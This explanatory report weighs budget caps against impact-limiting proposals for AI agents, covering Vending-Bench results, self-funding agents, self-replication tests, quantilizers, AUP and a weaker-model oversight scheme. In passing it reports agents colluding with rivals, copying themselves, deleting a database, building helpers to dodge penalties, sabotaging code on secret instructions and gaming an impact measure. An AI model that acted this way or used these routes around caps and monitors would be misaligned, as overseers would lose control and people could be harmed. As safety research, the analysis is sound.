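Claude Opus 5 had the highest average as of July 2026, $11,181.87, according to a news report relayed by TechFeed. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a person with a strong strategy could reach about $63,000, so Opus 5's average was about 18% of that.

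Subtracting the initial $500 leaves a profit of $10,682, or $1.22 for each hour of the simulated year. That is less than the hourly price of the historian's cheapest machine. The whole profit would rent the $20-an-hour machine for about 22 days. Even the strong human strategy earns about $7 an hour, so one vending machine could never pay for a large computer, however well an agent ran it.

The profit could perhaps cover the cost of the agent's own thinking. A run uses 60 to 100 million tokens, which would cost $600 to $1,000 at an assumed average of $10 per million, a tenth of the profit or less. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an unofficial summary, reports that the simulation already charges agents $100 per million tokens they write. If so, the profit is what remained after a charge well above most real prices.

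Luna's bill suggests that running a real business takes far more tokens than running a simulated one. At the same assumed price of $10 per million tokens, $20,000 would pay for 2 billion tokens in five months. At that rate, Luna would use 48 to 80 times as many tokens in a year as a simulated run does. Luna reads emails, watches security cameras and answers its employees at all hours, while the simulation skips from one decision to the next. An agent that easily covers its model costs in Vending-Bench could therefore fail to cover them in a real shop.

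A version called Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents in the same place, where they compete for customers and can trade and send each other money. In a round on 24 July, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with about $3,200. Opus 5 ended up with over a third less than it averaged alone, even though it had colluded with its rivals, according to the headline of the report that TechFeed relays. This was only one round, but a lower total is to be expected when sellers share a market. Such competition also counts against the earlier calculation in which agents double every 200 hours, because each new copy would compete with the others for customers.

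### Agents meant to fund themselves

In February 2026, the founder Sigil Wen was promoting Automaton, free software for building agents that pay for their own computers. Wen's public description of the software defines an automaton as an agent that runs continuously, improves and copies itself, needs no human operator, and "stops existing" if it cannot pay.

According to Bankless, the software checks the agent's wallet and tasks at regular intervals. The agent cuts back when its balance is low, and the program stops when the balance reaches zero. This hard limit depends on the balance, so the agent can lift it by earning money. Bankless finds it somewhat concerning that the design makes survival the goal rather than finishing a task.

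In an interview summarized in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen claimed that thousands of agents were already running on their own and competing to earn money from prediction markets and software subscriptions. He said they were also using up $1,000 of server credit within minutes.

Even if all of this is true, it doesn't establish that any of the agents paid its own way, because an agent with money in its wallet runs whether or not it has customers. The $1,000 is also hard to interpret without knowing how many agents spent it. If one agent spent it in ten minutes, its costs were $6,000 an hour, which very few businesses could cover, but if 2,000 agents shared it, each spent only 50 cents. A useful record would be a wallet's history over several months that separates customers' payments from the owner's deposits. Payments in digital currency usually leave a public trail, so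 Wen or someone else could compile that history.

The post *79 days 2370 spent 50 earned* by samiopenlife, on a blog written from an agent's point of view, reports a budget of $30 a day and a total income of $50. The budget works out to $1.25 an hour, so the income covered 40 hours of the 79 days. Nobody has verified these figures, though a project looking for publicity would have little reason to invent such poor ones.

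The agent tried five ways of earning money, and all of them failed within 40 days. A Japanese publishing site suspended the agent's account without giving a reason, and another site limited its activity so tightly that posting became impractical. Clients on one marketplace for agents rejected all its bids, and no jobs appeared on another.

By contrast, the thought experiment in *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* begins with a coding agent that has $50 and promptly wins a $40 job. An agent with samiopenlife's costs would need three such jobs every four days to break even. The agent on the blog won none, though that rate seems modest for a capable programmer. A larger budget would have let it run longer, but it might still have found no customers.

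*Self-Sovereign Agent* notes that agents also have no legal identity, so they have trouble opening bank accounts and depend on model and cloud companies that accept digital currency. One of Wen's services, Conway Cloud, gets around this by renting servers to agents without a person having to create an account, though the agents still depend on a company that can switch them off.

### Tests of self-replication

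To run a copy of itself on a rented machine, an agent must not only pay the rent but also open an account, which may require an identity check, install the copy and keep it running. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as making a complete, working copy on other machines without human supervision. The copy must include the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves.

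Agents built on commercial models usually can't meet this definition, because the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. They can copy the program that calls the model, but each copy needs an account with the developer, has to pay for every call and stops working if the developer closes the account. An agent built on a model that anyone can download can copy the model too, but it needs a machine large enough to run it.

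The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that their success in its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls these tests "simplified". BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* mentions growing success at obtaining computing resources and passing identity checks, both in controlled environments.

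Agents that score 60% could have very different chances of completing a whole replication. Suppose replication takes five steps: getting money, passing an identity check, renting a machine, copying the weights and keeping the copy running. If an agent has a 60% chance at each step and only one attempt, it completes all five about 8% of the time.

Most agents can try again, though, and in that case a budget has some effect. The chances below assume that each attempt costs $20 and that the agent repeats whichever step failed.

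| Budget | Attempts | Chance of completing all five steps |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 5 | 8% |
| $200 | 10 | 83% |
| $300 | 15 | 99% |

These chances hold only if each attempt is independent of the last and nobody reacts to the failures. A real provider might close the account after one failed identity check.

The average can also hide a step that the agent can't do at all. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time on four steps and never on the fifth also averages 60%, but it will not replicate on any budget. Separate results for each step would show much more clearly whether money is the limit. A cap would be a strong safeguard if raising the money were the only step agents couldn't do. But if they couldn't get past the identity check, that check would stop them from replicating even with unlimited money.

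Being able to self-replicate also doesn't mean an agent will try to. AISI reports no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that agents have tried to copy themselves in controlled tests elsewhere, but typically after something specific in the situation prompted them.

In one test in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, an automated process periodically scales down the services an agent has deployed, in order to reclaim resources. In another, an agent has to keep a service running as demand changes, and the testers observe whether it copies itself to do so. The test environment provides the computing resources in both cases, so the tests measure whether an agent respects quotas and instructions rather than whether it can pay for resources.

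People may also deliberately build agents that spread. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* warns that even people with few resources may soon be able to release AI "worms", programs that break into one machine after another and copy themselves to each. A worm runs on stolen machines, so its owner doesn't have to rent any, and the owner's budget hardly matters.

### What ran out first

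Money was the limit in three of the six cases below. In Project Vend and Vending-Bench 2, a larger balance alone would not have given the agent more computing power.

| Case | What kept the agent from getting more computing power |
|---|---|
| Project Vend | It couldn't make purchases without a person |
| Andon Market | Income, which didn't cover the shop's other costs, let alone extra machines |
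| Vending-Bench 2 | The business earns too little for a large machine, and the task is to sell snacks |
| samiopenlife's agent | A budget of $30 a day, which it couldn't add to because it found almost no paying customers |
| Automaton | The wallet balance, by design |
| AISI's tests | Unclear from an overall success rate |

Claudius had no access to computers, so a low cap would have made little difference there. Caps would matter most for the agent on the blog and for Automaton's agents, which pay their own running costs and have little or no proven income, so the owner's deposit largely determines how long they can run. If such agents become good at finding customers, the deposit will matter less, and an operator who wants a limit will need to cap what they spend.

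Agents may be able to earn more than the shop trials suggest. Luna has to pay rent and wages, and Claudius relied on people to carry boxes. An agent that writes software has none of these needs and can deliver its work instantly. A failed shop is therefore weak evidence about agents that do paid work online, and the blog describes only one such agent.

The simulations have the opposite weakness in one respect, because they leave out people who refuse to deal with an agent. They have no equivalent of a publishing site that suspends an account without explanation. The simulated vending business also pays a fee of only $2 a day, according to the unofficial summary, while Andon Market's rent is about $250 a day. Passing a test version of an identity check doesn't establish that an agent would pass a bank's, where staff may review suspicious cases and compare them with earlier fraud.

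Simulations also can't show what agents do when they run out of money. In Vending-Bench 2, an agent that misses the daily fee for ten days goes bankrupt. An agent with a real wallet could ask its owner for more money, appeal to strangers for donations as the operator in the DN42 case did, or look for a key that someone else had left exposed.

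## Proposals to limit impact itself

A budget cap restricts an agent's effects on the world only when those effects cost money. AI safety researchers have also proposed limiting the effects directly, which could cover harm that costs too little for a cap to prevent. But researchers have mostly tested these proposals in small simulated worlds, if at all, and each needs something an operator can't easily get, such as a reliable model of safe behaviour.

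### Choosing at random from the better options

An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action will take a disastrous action if that action scores highest. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an alternative called the quantilizer. It needs a trusted probability distribution over possible actions, such as how likely a sensible person would be to take each one. The quantilizer ranks these actions by how well they serve its task, keeps the best fraction q and picks one of those at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

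The historian could use the plans of experienced archivists as her trusted distribution. With q = 0.01, her agent might draw 1,000 such plans, rank them by speed and accuracy, and choose one of the best ten at random.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, gives a limit on the harm this can do:

> quantilizer's expected harm ≤ trusted distribution's expected harm ÷ q

If the archivists' plans do $10 of harm on average, the agent's do at most $10 ÷ 0.01 = $1,000.

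To see why, write P(a) for the probability that an archivist chooses plan a, Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer does, and c(a) for the harm, which is never negative. Plans outside the top 1% have Q(a) = 0. The plans inside it had a total probability of 1%, which must now become 100%, so each becomes 100 times as likely. No plan becomes more likely than that:

> Q(a) ≤ P(a) ÷ q

Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all plans gives the limit on expected harm.

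The quantilizer reaches the full $1,000 only if all the harm lies in the highest-scoring plans. Suppose one archivist in 100 would cut a corner that makes the plan fast but does $1,000 of damage. The archivists then do $10 of harm on average, while the quantilizer does $1,000 every time. If harm is unrelated to speed, the quantilizer's average stays at $10.

The proof holds for any costs that aren't negative, so nobody has to define harm for the limit to work. But the limit applies only to the average cost. If the archivists' $10 average comes from a 1-in-100,000 chance of a $1 million loss, the quantilizer could raise that chance to 1 in 1,000.

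A quantilizer should also be less likely to take other people's resources. MIRI lists this as one of its advantages, provided that such behaviour is very rare in the trusted distribution. An agent that only maximised its progress might use a university's machines without permission on every task. If one archivist in a million would do so, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do so at most once in 10,000 tasks.

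### What the guarantee needs

The trusted distribution must itself be safe. If the archivists did $10,000 of harm on average, the limit would be $1 million. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a discussion of problems in the theory of agents, compares quantilizing to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The choice is probably safe even though nobody has checked each apple. *Embedded Agency* also raises the problem of where to get a trusted distribution. Records of human behaviour are an obvious source, but they may include few examples of unusual situations, such as finding a stranger's access key during a routine task.

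The guarantee also holds only if the harm from an action doesn't depend on how many agents choose it. Suppose the fastest plan is to download a small library's whole catalogue at once, and one archivist in 100 would do this. The library's server fails if 100 users do it on the same day. Out of 1,000 archivists, about ten would, which is too few to crash the server, but 1,000 quantilizers with q = 0.01 would all do it. Each quantilizer is only 100 times as likely as an archivist to choose the plan, as the guarantee allows, yet the server is certain to fail.

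A single agent that makes many choices has the same problem. If a harm requires two particular choices in a row, quantilizing each one separately can make the harm 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as likely. To keep the total factor at 100 over 1,000 separate choices, the agent could discard only the worst 0.5% of its options each time, so it would behave almost exactly like the people it copies. Quantilizing the whole sequence as one decision avoids this compounding, but requires the agent to plan everything in advance.

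A more general objection is the loss of performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that building agents that optimise less strongly is unlikely to be worth that loss, because it restricts all of their planning and execution. Operators would get somewhat worse plans on every task, including the harmless ones.

### Defining a small effect

Another approach lets the agent look for the best plan but deducts points for side effects. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the general form:

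> score = success at the task − μ × impact

One proposal is to measure an AI's impact by comparing the expected future with the AI switched on to the expected future if it had never been switched on. A number, μ, sets how much weight this impact gets.

Impact is hard to limit because everything an AI does changes the future in some way. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, an AI makes a breakfast with apricots for a capricious voter, who votes differently because of the apricots and decides a very close election. The consequences are large, but many trivial events could have had them, so Armstrong and Levinstein don't want to count this as high impact. They look instead for changes that someone could have predicted.

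One suggestion in "Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" is to track millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI that took over the world would probably disturb some of them. This method might catch a global catastrophe but miss the deletion of PocketOS's database, since losing three months of car rental bookings has no noticeable effect on the weather or share prices. Tracking facts about the bookings would help, but someone would have to think of including them beforehand.

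Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact, even if each stays within its limit. They also describe a way to use this deliberately, in which two AIs each calculate one coordinate for aiming a laser at an asteroid. Each acts as if the other were switched off, in which case its own answer would achieve nothing, but the two answers together let the laser deflect the asteroid.

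*Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this research, still found many theoretical and practical problems in defining and implementing low impact.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) avoids listing facts about the world. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start from the observation that damage usually interferes with many goals at once. Breaking a vase, for instance, affects every goal that involves the vase. They therefore give the agent a set of other goals in addition to its task. For each one, the agent estimates its attainable value, meaning the reward it could expect if it pursued that goal from now on. It loses points for any action that changes these values:

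> penalty = sum over the other goals of |attainable value after the action − attainable value after doing nothing|

> score = task reward − λ × penalty ÷ total attainable value after doing nothing

The number λ sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose there are three other goals, each with an attainable value of 10 if the agent does nothing. An action that reduces these values to 4, 7 and 10 has a penalty of 6 + 3 + 0 = 9. With λ = 0.67, the agent loses 0.67 × 9 ÷ 30, or about 0.2 points. If the task is worth 1 point, the agent would still do it, but would prefer a way with a smaller penalty.

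The penalty counts gains as much as losses. If the agent acquired enough computing power to double all three values, the penalty would be 30 and the agent would lose 0.67 points. This makes AUP a fairly direct limit on resource acquisition, since the penalty is the same whether the agent bought the computing power, earned it, stole it or got it free. The agent also loses points for resisting shutdown, because an agent that is still running can achieve more than one that has been shut down.

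Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves between squares. The other goals were random, so nobody told the agent what counted as a side effect. The table compares an ordinary learning agent with two versions of AUP. One version compares the effects of acting and doing nothing after a single step, and the other follows those effects for up to nine steps.

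| Side effect to avoid | Ordinary agent | AUP, one step | AUP, up to nine steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Disabling an off-switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Saving a vase from a conveyor belt, then putting it back | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Stopping a moving pallet that isn't part of the task | Passed | Passed | Passed |

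The default was 30 random goals, but as few as five were enough to produce careful behaviour. This supports the idea that quite different goals depend on the same things staying intact.

The one-step version failed the off-switch test because shutdown was two steps away. If the agent did nothing for one step, it could still disable the switch on the next, so disabling it immediately seemed to make little difference. The penalty was only 1, but comparing with actual shutdown would have made it about 250. Comparing over more steps fixed this, but that agent also had a perfect model of its small world, and an agent working on the internet has no such model.

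*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) extended AUP to SafeLife, a set of much larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. With a single random goal besides the task, AUP agents completed the task and avoided many side effects, with a modest drop in performance. These results are encouraging, but SafeLife is still a game with known rules.

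Choosing λ is also difficult. In the gridworlds, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli found that a designer could apparently start with a very cautious agent and lower λ until the agent did something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein had already warned against relying on this method, because a designer might make a million small reductions while the AI does nothing, and the next one could take it straight past useful behaviour to dangerous behaviour.

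*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) shows the best-known failure of AUP, in which an agent may be able to build a helper that does what the agent would lose points for doing itself, while the agent's own measured abilities stay the same. Armstrong compares the general trick to that of someone who has to carry little cash, and who spends or drops it but keeps a bank card.

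### A penalty applied from outside

Language-model agents don't normally calculate how well they could pursue dozens of other goals. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace these calculations with the opinions of weaker models. The agent proposes several actions and scores them, and the weaker models then score them as well. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores from the weaker models and their scores for a designated safe action, such as doing nothing. Software outside the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

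> agent's score − λ × penalty

The software also adjusts λ after each choice. In the main experiment, with a target of 5% harmful choices, λ rises by 0.285 after each harmful choice and falls by 0.015 after each harmless one, so it stays level if one choice in 20 is harmful. If harm is more frequent, λ rises until the software picks only the safe action. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm can't exceed the target, provided that the safe action really is harmless, the weaker models can distinguish it from other actions, and the software receives feedback on whether each choice did harm.

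The proposal was tested on 300 real programming problems. For each one, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches, or proposed changes to the code, with different amounts of effort. The most thorough patch had a 50% chance of coming from an agent with secret instructions to insert a security flaw. The reviewers were ten separate calls to a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each given the patch and four random files.

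| How the software chose | Flawed patches accepted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the least thorough patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept close to its targets, but the reviewers seem to have added little. If an operator ignored them and took the most thorough patch for one problem in 11, chosen at random, and the least thorough patch for the rest, the operator could expect 5.0% flawed patches and 13.5% of problems solved. The method solved 14.3%, only two or three more problems out of 300. An advantage of the method is that it finds the right level of caution even when the operator doesn't know beforehand how often the agent misbehaves.

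The results were better in a text-based adventure game, where, with a target of 15%, the rate of ethical violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7% and the agent earned about as much reward as before.

Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method isn't well suited to very rare catastrophes. At PocketOS, λ would have risen only after the database was gone. The method also depends on someone discovering the harm. In the experiment, they knew which patches were flawed because they had arranged the flaws themselves, but an operator might not discover a flawed patch for months.

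### Money compared with impact

| | Budget cap | Quantilizer | AUP | Overman and Bayati's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can measure the quantity? | The provider, from its billing records | Nobody has to measure harm, but someone must supply the trusted distribution | The agent, using its own estimates | Weaker models, with someone reporting harm afterwards |
| Can someone enforce it from outside the agent? | Yes | Yes, if outside software draws and chooses the actions | Not in the versions tested | Yes, if every action goes through the software |
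| Does it cover harm that costs nothing? | No | Yes, on average | Yes, if the harm changes what the agent could achieve | Yes, if the weaker models notice it |
| Does the agent have a reason to get around it? | Yes, if the task needs more money | Less than an agent that maximises | Yes, if it can lower the measured penalty | Yes, if it can mislead the weaker models |

The main advantage of money is that the provider can count it without understanding the agent. AUP relies on the agent's estimates of what it could achieve, so the agent helps determine its own penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein have a similar worry about their proposal, that an AI that modified itself might also change the part that calculates its impact.

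The corresponding weakness of a cap is that an agent short of computing power still benefits from getting more elsewhere. AUP makes the extra computing power unattractive, but it can give the agent a reason to disguise what it has done. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli saw a simple case of this when they changed AUP to compare each situation with one in which the agent had never acted. The agent saved the vase from the conveyor belt, collected its reward and put the vase back so that it would break, because an intact vase kept adding to the penalty.

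A spending cap limits impact better when the harm itself has a price, as traffic from a cloud server does. At $0.05 per gigabyte, a $50 cap that takes effect at once limits the traffic to 1,000 gigabytes, though it doesn't limit how fast the traffic arrives. When an agent deletes a database, the harm has no evident upper limit relative to the money spent, so a cap does almost nothing to limit the damage.

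A tight cap can make spending a worse guide to harm. *Embedded Agency* describes how selecting strongly for a proxy can break its connection with what people care about. Suppose an agent can finish its task by renting $300 of machines, finish 80% of it by renting $90 of machines, or finish all of it with a key it found in someone else's files. Without a cap, it may well rent the machines. With a $100 cap, it can finish the task only by using the key. If it has no objection to doing that, the account will show less spending even though the agent has done more harm.

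### The case for a crude limit

An operator can set a cap today for any agent, without knowing its goals. Nobody has shown that AUP works for an agent with a browser and a company's passwords, and a quantilizer for such an agent would need a trusted distribution that nobody has built yet. A cap can already limit runaway loops and oversized cloud bills, which would go unchecked if operators waited for a better measure.

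A cap also gives people a reason to check on an agent. When the historian's agent reaches its cap, she can look at what it has done before giving it more budget. An agent whose impact penalty is slightly too weak might continue for weeks without prompting anyone to check.

Operators can also use ideas from the research on impact without calculating penalties. AUP penalizes actions that change what is possible afterwards, which suggests restricting actions that nobody can undo. A gateway can count deletions, outgoing messages and new accounts, and it can hold irreversible actions for a day or two. Railway's delay on deletions would have given PocketOS time to cancel the request. Such rules are also crude, because they treat a worthless test file and a customer database alike unless someone distinguishes them, but software outside the agent can enforce them.

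The case for a cap weakens if it makes operators careless about other safeguards. Suppose an agent with narrow access has a 0.1% chance of causing a serious accident during a job, and one with full access has a 1% chance. A cap that halves the number of actions roughly halves either risk. An operator who sets the cap and keeps access narrow lowers the risk to about 0.05%. An operator who grants full access because the cap makes it feel safe faces a risk of about 0.5%, five times the risk with narrow access and no cap.
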